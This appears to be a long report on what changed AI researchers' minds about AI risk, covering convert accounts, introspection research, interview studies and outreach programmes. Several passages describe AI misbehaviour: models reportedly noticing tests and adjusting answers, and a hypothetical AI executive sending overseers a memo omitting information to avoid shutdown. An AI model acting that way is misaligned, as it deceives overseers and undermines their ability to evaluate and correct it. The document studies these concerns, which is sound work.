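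In *Diary of a Doomer*, a researcher who has argued about AI risk for 12 years recalls arriving at Reed College in 2007 thinking of AI as pure science fiction. A fellow student, a fan of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, convinced the researcher that the creation of AI would be the most important event in human history. After learning that AI was a real research subject, the researcher took every related course the college offered, but still thought human-like AI was unlikely within a lifetime.

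This writer had a sense of what was at stake before starting a career in machine learning, so the case is less useful for judging how to persuade established researchers, who, like Bengio, already have a research programme and a reputation to protect.

### Laboratory researchers in 2026

Jacob Coxon worked for three years on pretraining, in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and claiming that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

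Jacob Coxon had been concerned about AI risk for some time. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he had moved to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. A week before resigning, he switched from training models to researching how to make them safer, but this didn't relieve his "feeling of impending doom".

Coxon's reasons came partly from his daily work. According to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them and adjust their answers, and that this had become routine in his work. In 2022, Ngo and colleagues had described such behaviour mainly as something to expect from more capable systems. Coxon also said that the systems were becoming harder to monitor while companies were under pressure to move fast. He had not seen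 Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but he worried about where the pressure would lead.

The catastrophe he feared was an intelligence explosion. He told AFP in November that self-improving AI could compress decades of research into months and lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027 (The Standard, *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants*, 2026). He described the break-in at Hugging Face as a warning, but said that current models could not cause extinction.

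Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving two months early but kept his OpenAI shares. When a professor at Stanford pressed him on this in November, he called them "blood money" and said he liked money. According to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he also said at the event, without questioning the danger of AI, that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave, since he might have done more good by staying and working on safety. Days later he promised to give the value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organizations.

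Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, stayed in his job. In a blog post that September, he warned that advanced models' reasoning was becoming harder to inspect, and feared that nobody was ready for machine intelligence to keep growing so quickly. Only someone with access to the models can easily check the first claim. RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji* reports that he also called for a coordinated slowdown and for governments to step in.

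Several safety researchers spoke up in the week Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*, he says he meant superintelligence produced by recursive self-improvement, which was "happening faster than we thought". Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. He now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), and joined OpenAI's nonprofit safety team. Both men had accepted the arguments for AI risk years earlier, so their statements are evidence about timelines but don't show which argument persuades a sceptic.

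Researchers can also resign for different reasons. NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans* lists Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, among recent departures. He left Google DeepMind after it signed a deal with the Pentagon that permitted "killer drones".

### Less worried, or unable to decide

Few people have described understanding the case for AI risk and then becoming less worried. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, is the clearest example, but he is a safety researcher. Until recently he directed a British government programme on safeguarded AI, and he was the lead author of a paper on guaranteed safety with Bengio, Russell and others. He described himself as "the most formal-verification of the formal-verification guys", meaning he wanted mathematical proofs that AI systems would behave safely.

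In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he explains why he has lowered his estimated probability of doom to 5%. He has moved toward moral realism, the view that some things are right or wrong regardless of what anyone thinks, and hopes for coalitions of aligned AI systems.

If capable minds tend to discover moral truths and care about them, then intelligence and goals are not as separate as Bostrom claimed. But a machine could understand a moral truth without acting on it, just as it could understand human intentions without acting on them. Dalrymple became less worried by rejecting a philosophical premise that most machine learning researchers have never examined, so his reasoning may not persuade many of them.

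In *How I failed to form views on AI safety*, a writer with a mathematics degree who studied algorithms and machine learning describes failing to reach a conclusion, partly for social reasons. The writer was afraid of deciding that AI risk did not matter, and so "didn't really want to" decide. The writer also found it hard to talk to people with strong views without understanding how they thought, and resolved to have safer and more personal conversations.

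The academics who feared looking like crackpots felt pressure not to worry about AI risk, while this writer felt pressure to worry. Either kind of pressure can keep people from working out what they think, as well as from saying it.

### The accounts compared

The table includes only what each person named. Only Bengio and Hinton describe a clear change of mind, so only they plainly fit this report's definition of a convert.

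| Person | Argument named | Event or experience named | Date | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Human-level AI is near, digital machines would then surpass people, anyone could misuse them, and nobody can control an AI agent | ChatGPT, GPT-4, then Auto-GPT | Winter and spring 2023 | Signed the March letter, moved toward safety research |
| Hinton | Digital learning may beat the brain's, copies share knowledge, and control is a useful subgoal | PaLM explaining a joke | Spring 2023 | Left Google, partly to speak freely |
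| Duvenaud | Humans and other primates, and later people losing their influence over institutions | Getting to know safety researchers | Before February 2022 | Began and dropped safety papers, later joined a safety team for a time |
| Writer of *Diary of a Doomer* | Creating AI would be the most important event in history | Meeting a Kurzweil fan at college | 2007 | Took every available course related to AI |
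| Coxon | Self-improving AI that nobody understands | Models that notice tests, AI break-ins | 2026 | Switched to safety work, then resigned |
| Pachocki | Models are improving faster than people are preparing | Models' reasoning getting harder to inspect | September 2026 | Called for a coordinated slowdown, stayed at OpenAI |
| Dalrymple | Moral realism, as a reason for less worry | None | Recently | Turned toward a different approach to alignment |
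| Writer of *How I failed to form views on AI safety* | None that settled the matter | Difficult conversations with people who had strong views | Not given | Sought safer conversations |

The events column shows that what changes a person's mind depends a lot on what they see at work. Hinton was at Google when PaLM surprised him, and Coxon encountered models in his job that noticed they were being tested, while Bengio, a university professor, reacted to products that anyone could try. An outsider who only reads about a model noticing a test has to trust someone else's description and will probably be less impressed.

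Control also comes up in most of the worried accounts, but in different forms. Hinton talks about a machine that learns to seek control, Duvenaud about institutions that no longer depend on people, and Coxon about engineers who can no longer supervise their own systems.

### Who is missing

The table leaves out people who changed their minds quietly, and there may be many. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but "express fear privately" (quoted in International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that its more senior employees are generally more concerned. Neither man can speak for university researchers or for companies where he hasn't worked. Hinton's remark about self-censorship suggests that public silence at any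 company is hard to interpret.

These researchers also belong to a small circle. Hinton was Bengio's mentor, and Duvenaud works at the university where Hinton taught. Hinton told Lazarus that he regularly talked to Ilya Sutskever, his former student and then OpenAI's chief scientist, who was "quite concerned". Hinton and Bengio may have reached their conclusions without consulting each other in early 2023, but they had shared ideas about neural networks for decades, so the same things may have surprised them both.

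Journalists chose many of the other accounts. They wanted to hear from Turing Award winners in the spring of 2023 and from lab staff in September 2026. Few people would have heard from a mid-career researcher who became worried in 2021 and changed topic without announcing it.

The largest group missing from these accounts is probably the researchers who heard the arguments and carried on as before, or who disliked them. LeCun has explained himself at length, but most researchers who weren't persuaded have no reason to write about it. Suppose that 1,000 researchers hear the paperclip story. It worries 10 and puts off 100, and the rest forget it. If half of the worried researchers write about it, but only one in a hundred of those put off by it do so, a reader will find five accounts of the story working and one of it backfiring.

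## How far converts' own explanations can be trusted

Even researchers who write about their change of mind may be mistaken about what caused it. Psychologists have often found people making this kind of mistake. In the best-known example, shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the one on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position when asked to explain their choice.

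Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, showed 52 passersby four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality, and why. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When interviewers asked whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

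Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often can't observe the process that leads them to a judgment, so they infer a plausible cause and report that instead. In another of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional effect, but 86% of the students who had read the description said it made the scene stronger. Students who hadn't read it were shown it afterwards and predicted much the same effect, so the first group's reports about themselves were no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

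On this theory, people report a cause correctly when it is conspicuous and plausible. ChatGPT was both, so a researcher who credits it with changing their mind may well be right, but would probably credit it even if it had mattered very little.

Other people's influence is much easier to miss. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley staged emergencies and found that each bystander was less likely to help when more people were present. However they phrased the question, the bystanders denied that the others had affected them. A researcher whose respected colleague has just become worried about AI may be no better at noticing that colleague's influence.

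Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong about why they acted. They also admitted that shoppers in their stocking study may have denied being influenced by the stockings' position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite this study as proof that introspection is untrustworthy misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. Researchers who reconsider their careers over several months also have plenty of good reasons to find, unlike shoppers choosing between identical stockings.

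### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting every later sign of detection. They usually explained the choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had.

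Independent raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations just as detailed, emotional and confident as the others. Hinton's story about PaLM explaining a joke is also detailed and confident, which makes it memorable but not necessarily accurate. The experiment gives less reason to doubt that he changed his mind, because it tested preferences about strangers' faces that people had formed in seconds, and he had held his earlier view for decades.

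### Remembering too little change, or too much

People can also forget that they once held a different opinion. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment that George Goethals and Richard Reckman published in 1973. High school students gave their opinions on 30 issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children between districts to integrate schools. One to two weeks later, Goethals and Reckman put the students in groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth student who secretly worked for them and argued the other side.

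Most of the students who had supported busing turned against it. Goethals and Reckman then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, and warned that they would check the answers against the first questionnaire. On average, the former supporters recalled having opposed busing, and more strongly than the original opponents recalled opposing it. Nobody said the discussion had changed their mind. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their opinions accurately.

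Wolfe and Williams, in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, found a similar pattern with reading. Students stated their beliefs about spanking children, later read a one-sided text, and then tried to recall their original beliefs. Their recollections leaned toward what they now believed.

This error can't explain the public converts, who report a large change, but it suggests that researchers' own accounts are a poor guide to smaller changes. A researcher who read Russell in 2019 and came to find the alignment problem slightly more interesting may now sincerely say that they always found it interesting. If arguments mostly change people's views in small steps, people will under-report the effect of those arguments.

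Religious converts seem to make the opposite error. In the 1980s, sociologists such as David Snow and Richard Machalek described how converts reinterpret their past in light of the new belief and come to see their earlier life as a time of blindness. Groups also teach newcomers what a conversion story should sound like. When James Beckford interviewed Jehovah's Witnesses in the 1970s, their stories followed the movement's teaching about how people come to the truth. These sociologists seldom had a record of what converts had believed beforehand, so they could describe the pattern better than they could measure how much of it was invented.

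*Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* compared what American voters expected before the 2024 election with what they later remembered expecting. Harris voters remembered being more optimistic than they had said they were, and Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic. In both groups, these errors made their feelings after the result easier to explain.

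Scientists consider it respectable to change one's mind because of new evidence. Bengio writes that changing one's views in response to new evidence or arguments is essential to science. A researcher who thinks this way has more reason to remember being persuaded by an impressive demonstration than by a worried friend, a fear of death, or an old argument they should have taken seriously the first time.

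### When people do report accurately

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion too sweeping. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that people can report what they were paying attention to if asked for those particular thoughts while they are still in memory. In one experiment they cite, people sorting cards stated the rule they were following on each trial, and broke it in only 11 of 34,408 trials.

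On their account, people make errors when asked about something they never attended to, or when the question comes so late and is so general that guessing is easier than remembering. "Why do you suppose you did that?" invites a guess. A person's statement that they solved a problem in stages proves very little, but if they name the stages, and those fit the other evidence, they have probably remembered them.

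Parts of Bengio's essay meet this standard better than others. He recalls a specific thought, that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures, and this fits with his having published papers on what such systems lacked. He is much vaguer when he says that his concern "gradually grew" over two seasons. He wrote both accounts months after the events, though, and *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that people generally reveal more about a decision while they are making it than afterwards.

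Ericsson and Simon also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that such a report is fairly reliable for what it contains, but not for what it leaves out. So Hinton's mention of PaLM is decent evidence that he noticed the joke and thought about it, but his failure to mention any book on AI risk is poor evidence that no book influenced him.

### What Hinton said in 2015

A convert's memory matters less when someone wrote down what the convert said earlier. In 2015 Hinton, then working for Google, gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London where Bostrom also spoke. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes their conversation afterwards. Hinton expected AI "no sooner than 2070" and put himself "in the camp that is hopeless". Earlier that day, Bostrom had complained about people who make no effort to control AI because they think it is hopeless. But when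 Bostrom asked Hinton what he meant, Hinton said that political systems would use AI to terrorize people.

The reporter then asked Hinton whether an AI could be controlled. He compared this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He said a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but that less intelligent things do not have "a good track record" of controlling more intelligent ones.

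So Hinton already doubted, eight years before he went public, that people could control machines smarter than themselves. That is the main premise of the gorilla problem, but he mentioned it only in passing. In 2015 he would not consider any date before 2070 for the arrival of such machines. By 2023 he was saying that they might arrive in 20 years or in five.

The old interview mostly supports his own explanation. In 2023 he claimed only to have ignored the threat, which doesn't require disbelieving in it. His claim that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would surpass people fits the interview less well, because in 2015 he seemed to take for granted that they eventually would. He may have been speaking loosely or changed his mind more than once in between. He may also have exaggerated the contrast, as converts tend to.

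In 2015 Bostrom asked Hinton why he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments, but the truth was that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet". He later gave his age as a reason for leaving Google, not for worrying more about AI. But a scientist who no longer expects to make many discoveries has less to lose by taking the danger seriously.

### What Bengio said in 2019

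The best dated record of Bengio's earlier view is the 2019 argument on LeCun's Facebook page, where he accepted much of Russell's case but thought the danger was not near. He described that view the same way in 2023, so his recollection is reliable on this point.

He writes that in those days it "never even crossed my mind" to question whether some code should not be available to everyone, which seems too strong. But in February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and researchers argued about the decision for months. Perhaps he meant only that he never seriously doubted his own commitment to openness. He concedes that cognitive biases probably still affect his thinking.

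### Rival explanations for 2023

Visible progress in AI is the best-supported explanation, since Hinton and Bengio both named particular systems that appeared before they spoke out. But progress wasn't enough to alarm LeCun, and Duvenaud was worried without it. Duvenaud's interview predates ChatGPT, so hindsight can't have produced his account.

The new systems probably had their effect by shortening timelines, so this explanation is compatible with the first. The dated statements confirm that both men's timelines shortened, as did the forecasts of surveyed researchers in general. But they don't show whether the men's timelines shortened before or after they became worried, and someone who becomes frightened for another reason may then find early dates more believable.

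The influence of colleagues is harder to judge, and the research on bystanders is a reason not to take anyone's denial of it as final. Bengio said that he and Hinton reached similar conclusions without talking to each other. But he ended his essay by thanking 15 people, including David Krueger and Sören Mindermann, who had both written about existential risk before he did. Authors usually thank people for comments on a draft, so this proves little, but he was clearly in contact with worried researchers. Hinton was in regular contact with Sutskever, and he announced his concern about a month after Bengio signed the March letter.

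Colleagues may have influenced when researchers spoke publicly more than what they believed, since someone who is privately worried takes less risk by speaking after others have. If so, Hinton and Bengio's example would have mattered most for the hundreds of people who signed the statement at the end of May, after these two best-known converts had spoken.

Leaving an employer is the weakest explanation for the converts' change of mind. Bengio had no company to leave. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, which would account for a louder warning in May 2023, but he had told a reporter while still employed there that he doubted AI could be controlled. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and remains unworried, but he left to start his own AI company, so his incentives hardly changed.

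The reasons people give for resigning should also be treated with some caution. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering*, a review of experiments on memory after decisions, describes how people's memories shift in favour of the option they chose. One study in the review found this more often when the options had been about equally attractive. People who found the decision to leave hard may therefore remember it as clearer than it was.

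### Necessary, but not what changed

Nisbett and Wilson also noted that the factor they varied in their experiments may have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, so people could be right to name something else as more important. Similarly, Russell's book may have been necessary to change Bengio's mind but not sufficient.

Suppose that a researcher's estimate of a catastrophe within 20 years is the chance of human-level AI by then, multiplied by the chance that such AI would lead to catastrophe. The argument about misaligned machines affects the second number. ChatGPT mostly affects the first. With invented figures:

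| | Human-level AI 5% likely within 20 years | Human-level AI 90% likely within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects the argument (0.1% chance of catastrophe if it arrives) | 0.005% | 0.09% |
| Accepts the argument (20% chance of catastrophe if it arrives) | 1% | 18% |

Bengio was roughly in the bottom left cell in 2019 and had moved to the bottom right by the spring of 2023. If asked what changed, he would correctly name ChatGPT and GPT-4. But a colleague in the top row who saw the same systems would also have an 18-fold increase, from 0.005% to 0.09%, and no reason to change research topic. A third researcher, who already expected human-level AI soon and then read Russell, would go from 0.09% to 18% and credit the book.

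So converts can report accurately what changed and still mislead people about which arguments matter. Whichever ingredient arrives last gets the credit.

This makes it plausible that Bengio needed the argument to change his mind, but it doesn't show that he needed to read it in 2019. He started reading more about AI safety in 2023, once he was already concerned, and would have come across the argument then. Hinton fits the same pattern, since he doubted that people could control smarter machines long before he was alarmed. But these are only two cases, and almost every leading researcher had heard about the danger by 2023, so there is almost nobody to compare them with.

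### A record that could settle it

A better record would log researchers' beliefs at regular intervals, before anyone knew who would convert. Every three months, say, a panel could privately estimate when human-level AI will arrive and how likely a catastrophe would be if it did. They could also note which systems they had tried, what they had read, and which colleagues had spoken to them about the risk. Each explanation predicts a different log:

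| If this moved the researcher | The log would probably show |
|---|---|
| An argument | A higher estimate of the danger if human-level AI arrives, soon after reading |
| New systems | An earlier date for human-level AI, soon after trying one |
| Colleagues | A change soon after a colleague's announcement, mostly among people who know or admire that colleague |
| Leaving an employer | Worry in the private answers before the resignation, and in public only afterwards |

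To test whether an argument prepares people for later evidence, the organizers could randomly assign half the panel to read a good statement of it and the other half to read something unrelated, then compare the two groups' views after the next startling AI system appears. If the table of invented figures is roughly right, the groups might look similar at first and diverge when the system appears, so a test that ended on the day of the reading would miss the effect.

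Some researchers could also think aloud while reading the argument or trying the new system. This would come closer to the conditions in which Ericsson and Simon trusted people's reports.

The panel would have to be large, because if 2% of researchers became seriously worried in a year, a panel of 1,000 would include only 20 converts. That is too few to divide among four explanations, so the organizers would do better to study small shifts in members' estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. Asking for these estimates four times a year may also make members think about the risk more than they otherwise would, so some of them should answer only at the beginning and the end.

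## Interviews with researchers and reports from outreach organizers

In 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, presented two of the main arguments about AI risk to 97 machine learning researchers and recorded their answers. Five to six months later, Gates wrote to most of them again to ask whether the conversation had made any difference. This is only a partial record of which arguments moved researchers, but nobody seems to have kept a complete one.

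The interviews ran from 2 February to 4 March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT was released. Ninety-two of the researchers had submitted papers to the 2021 rounds of NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and Gates found the other five through recommendations. In a talk, Gates (2022) said the invitation did not mention risks from advanced AI, to avoid biasing the sample. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates often argued back, so the interviews were more like debates than questionnaires.

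The group was young. Thirty-eight of the 97 were doctoral students, three were full professors, and the median age was about 30.

### Accepting and rejecting the same argument

Both arguments concern machines that don't exist yet, so Gates first asked researchers whether there would ever be AI that could replace every current human job, including a chief executive's or a scientist's. Seventy-three researchers (75%) said at some point that there would. Of these, 32% expected it within 50 years, 40% in 50 to 200 years and 18% later than that, while 28% gave a very wide range. Several people gave more than one answer.

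Thirty people said at some point that such AI would never arrive, yet nine of them also estimated when it might. In the four cases Gates's team checked, the estimate came later in the conversation, so these people had probably changed their minds.

To illustrate the alignment problem, Gates described an AI chief executive whose owner tells it to maximize profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Gates then asked about the argument that very intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended them to", and that this is dangerous.

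In the example of instrumental subgoals, an AI chief executive notices that its plans fail because people shut it down, so it sends its overseers a one-page memo that leaves out some information. Gates asked whether such systems would have an incentive to act "to ensure that they are not shut off" or held back from their goals, and whether this is also dangerous.

| | Alignment argument | Shutdown argument |
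|---|---|---|
| Gave some answer | 95 | 91 |
| Called it valid at some point | 55 | 55 |
| Called it invalid at some point | 58 | 51 |
| Must have done both | at least 18 | at least 15 |

Gates's team counted a researcher as accepting an argument if they ever called it valid. By that rule, 58% of those who answered accepted the alignment argument and 60% accepted the shutdown argument. If the team had counted anyone who ever called an argument invalid as rejecting it, the figures would have been at most 39% and 44%.

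Some of the people who said both things may have changed their minds during the hour. The wording of the questions also makes mixed answers more likely, because each question combines a claim about how a system will behave with a claim that this behaviour is dangerous. LeCun, for example, accepts that bad objectives cause bad behaviour but not that this is a great danger, so it is hard to say whether he would have called the argument valid.

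### The reasons they gave

Researchers who rejected the alignment argument often said that ordinary progress in AI would solve such problems, though Gates's team warned that this category covered many different answers. Others said that people would catch failures by testing systems before release, that designers would not write the kind of objective the argument assumes, or that alignment doesn't have to be perfect. Some pointed out that humans are also misaligned with each other, and thought this limited how bad the problem could be. The most common objections to the shutdown argument were that nobody would design the training objective that way and that people or other AI systems would be watching.

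LeCun raised many of these objections in his 2019 debate with Russell. Only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. Many of them therefore probably reached the objections on their own, without having followed that debate.

Gates's example may have encouraged one of these objections. The AI chief executive in the story has an owner who states its goal and a loss function that depends on human approval, so a listener will naturally suggest a better loss function. That objection would have been harder to make if Gates had started with the program that collected useless keys despite a sound reward.

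About 30% of reinforcement learning researchers never accepted the alignment argument, compared with 57% of computer vision researchers. Reinforcement learning researchers encounter reward hacking most often, which fits the idea that engineers accept arguments about failures they have already seen. But each group had only about 20 people, and the vision researchers were also the least likely to have heard of AI safety.

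People who accepted the alignment argument usually expected advanced AI to arrive eventually, but many who expected it still rejected the argument. Seventeen researchers said they worried more about people misusing AI, and 11 thought advanced AI was less dangerous than other large-scale risks.

### What lasted

At the end of some interviews, Gates asked whether the person had changed their mind about anything, and 24 of the 58 who answered (41%) said yes. Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, especially those who seemed frustrated. If everyone who didn't answer would have said no, the share of all interviewees who said yes would be 25%.

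Of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment research, 13 were potentially interested. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Those who declined mostly had other priorities, wanted to see the problem in current systems first, or felt too far from the forefront to be useful.

Gates asked this question mainly of people who had accepted the arguments, which makes the interest look more widespread than it was. But among those who answered, people who had accepted the alignment argument were about as likely to be interested (nine of 37) as those who hadn't (four of 13).

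On 29 July 2022 Gates emailed 86 of the 97 interviewees, and 82 replied. Forty-two of them (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work.

The 12 people who reported a new action had all either turned down alignment research during the interview or not answered that question, and none of the 13 who had expressed interest was among them. A quarter of the people who had turned it down later reported doing something new. At that rate, about three of the 11 interested people who replied would have done so too. The numbers are small, but they are a reason to be careful with outreach reports that count interested people. Almost all of the 12 had never heard of AI alignment before, so perhaps the interview mattered most to people who were new to the subject.

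The email's question was yes-or-no, so nobody knows what the new actions were or in which direction beliefs had moved. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. Gates's team thought this meant that even unconvinced people had found the discussion interesting. Some of them may also have left more confident in their objections.

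Between the interviews and the email, in April and May 2022, companies released several striking new systems, including PaLM, the model whose explanation of a joke shocked Hinton. A researcher who took AI more seriously in July than in February might have credited Gates with a change that PaLM had caused. There was no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else. Gates also noted that Russia invaded Ukraine during the interviews, and that this may have made people more willing to think about catastrophes.

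### The weaknesses Gates's team admits

The team names two large weaknesses, one of which is that Gates didn't ask every interviewee the same questions. Gates added some questions partway through the project and decided when to ask others based on how interested the person seemed. This most weakens the figures for changed minds and for interest in alignment research.

The team turned the conversations into numbers by having one person read most of the transcripts and attach labels such as "valid", with some help and correction from Gates. The team calls the process "somewhat haphazard". The labelling was not blind, and Gates didn't check all of it. People talking freely seldom say that an argument is valid or invalid. They say that it's an interesting point, or that they can see it happening but not any time soon, and a labeller who knows what the project is about has to decide which label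 fits. A second, independent labeller would have shown how often two people choose different labels.

The team published many of the transcripts, so others can still do this.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

Marius Hobbhahn (2022), in *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, described much less formal conversations. He had between 100 and 200 of them, depending on what counts as one, as a master's and doctoral student in Tübingen, Germany. Some were long, and others lasted a few minutes in front of a poster he had made in about an hour. Most of the people were doctoral students, and only a handful were professors.

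Hobbhahn found most of the researchers he talked to more open than he had expected. But if he started with extinction, they were less likely to take him seriously. Some thought he wanted attention, or suspected a "Pascal's mugging", which means pressing someone to act on a tiny chance because the stakes are enormous. Hobbhahn had some sympathy. He reacts the same way to claims that nuclear power plants or too much fertilizer will end civilization, because he can't picture how it would happen.

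Starting with a technical problem worked better, for example that engineers can't look inside a neural network and see why it behaves as it does. In his simplest version, he asked people to consider how good GPT-3 was and how fast such models were improving, and then to imagine a similar system in ten years that nobody understood or could control. That was usually enough to make listeners think somebody should work on this.

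Hobbhahn told readers in the comments that many of the conversations did get to extinction, but only after about half an hour. One reader pointed out that even the poster mentioned catastrophic outcomes from AI more powerful than humans, and asked what would count as alarmist. Hobbhahn replied that there is a big difference between saying that the arguments are plausible but experts are very unsure, and saying "We're all gonna die". So his advice is about the order of topics and the speaker's tone, and doesn't change the argument itself.

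Doctoral students and postdocs who wanted to read more tended to take a paper seriously, even an unreviewed one, but not a blog post. Hobbhahn also said that detailed accounts of how deep learning could go wrong, such as one by Ajeya Cotra, usually worked well. But researchers who read her essay in Gates and Burns's reading test, *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, tended not to like it. The difference may be partly because somebody is there to answer questions in a conversation.

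Senior people dismissed the problem more quickly. Hobbhahn offered three reasons: their status depends on their current field, he was a student talking to professors, and they had seen many waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. One commenter, whose father works close to machine learning, thought the memory of past hype explained most of it.

Gates's interviews don't fit this pattern neatly. The researchers who accepted the arguments in those interviews tended to be more heavily cited and to come from higher-ranked universities. But citations don't measure seniority, since a doctoral student can be heavily cited, and neither Gates nor Hobbhahn interviewed enough professors to say much about them. Gates's team also compared so many pairs of characteristics that some would have correlated by chance.

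Hobbhahn found that even people who agreed that the problem was very important rarely changed what they did. They knew that AI safety was not an established academic field and that working on it could mean fewer publications. Many preferred to redescribe their existing research so that it sounded more like safety, which Hobbhahn admits he had also done. They cared most about finding a way to combine safety with an academic career, so he suggested topics close to their own. Someone who trained neural networks might study how they work internally, and someone in reinforcement learning might study how to design rewards.

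He eventually stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some researchers were worried. He thought that being pressed to agree feels like a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. When asked whether people came to accept that the risk of extinction was more than negligible, he said that they probably didn't in the first conversation, but that several later found it more and more plausible. He also knew of people who had moved into AI safety after talking to him.

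He thought such conversations had become much easier over about three years, but he couldn't tell why. AI had improved, and some respected academics now took the risk seriously. But he might also have got better at explaining, earned more trust as a doctoral student, or lowered his standards.

In a later comment on his own post, Hobbhahn wrote that he had since talked to fewer academics and more lawmakers, journalists and people from civil society. He said people generally seemed much more receptive, and that the idea that humans are building something smarter than themselves without knowing how to control it turned out to be "quite intuitively scary". Most people still did nothing about it. Probably fewer than one in ten took action, but that was more than he had expected.

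### Calls with established researchers

Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that held one-to-one calls about AI safety with mid-career machine learning professionals. It spoke with 311 of them between December 2023 and June 2025, then closed for lack of money. The calls averaged 37 minutes and usually covered the catastrophic risks, research topics close to the person's own, and specific jobs or grants.

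Of the 52% of callers who gave feedback straight after the call, 78% said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety, so about 41% of all callers are known to have felt this way.

Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* gave more detail at an earlier stage, after 161 calls and 86 replies:

| Reported effect of the call | Replies | Share of all 161 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sped up involvement by up to 3 months | 53 | 33% |
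| Sped it up by 3 to 12 months | 12 | 7% |
| Significantly changed the person's path | 3 | 2% |
| Did not speed it up | 18 | 11% |
| No reply | 75 | 47% |

Most of the success is therefore a head start of less than three months. That may be worthwhile, and Arkose argued that speeding up a professor by one to three months was a great outcome. But the question is worded as if the person would have gotten involved anyway, so the answers can't be used to distinguish someone newly worried from someone who already planned to get involved.

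The people on these calls were also self-selected. Arkose sent 200 to 500 emails a week to researchers with papers accepted at the main conferences, and 2.3% responded. If every response had led to a call, the 179 calls from these emails would have taken nearly 8,000 emails. The researchers who ignored the emails, whose views Arkose did not learn, are probably the hardest to persuade.

Still, many of those who did respond were new to the subject. Some months before it closed, Arkose estimated that 46% of the people who came through cold emails had known nothing about AI safety, and that another 25% had heard only vague arguments. Arkose said its pitch to them varied a lot, but often stressed that AI safety is a serious field with funding and papers at top conferences. With professors, it often discussed open grants. This pitch addresses the career worries Hobbhahn had described, and someone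 can act on it without becoming more afraid of AI.

Bad outreach might also do harm. When a reader asked why funders had turned Arkose down, Arkose suggested they might fear that a poor call would put senior researchers off the subject, but stressed that this was a guess. None of its published figures would show such an effect, since a researcher annoyed by a call would have little reason to fill in the form.

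### Talking about extinction anyway

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author with Yudkowsky of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks it is a mistake to avoid talking about extinction. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he argues that people notice when speakers push a concern they consider secondary, because their arguments come out slightly wrong. Listeners then conclude that the speakers are confused or not being frank. He adds that measures against AI-made weapons or fake videos wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence, and he fears there is no time to introduce the subject of extinction gradually.

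He says that listeners respond far better to frank talk than to safer topics. His evidence comes mostly from conversations with elected officials since mid-2023. At one dinner, people who were supposed to be concerned about AI brought up terrorists. A sitting official answered that he was much more worried about self-improving AI that could kill everyone and might exist within three years.

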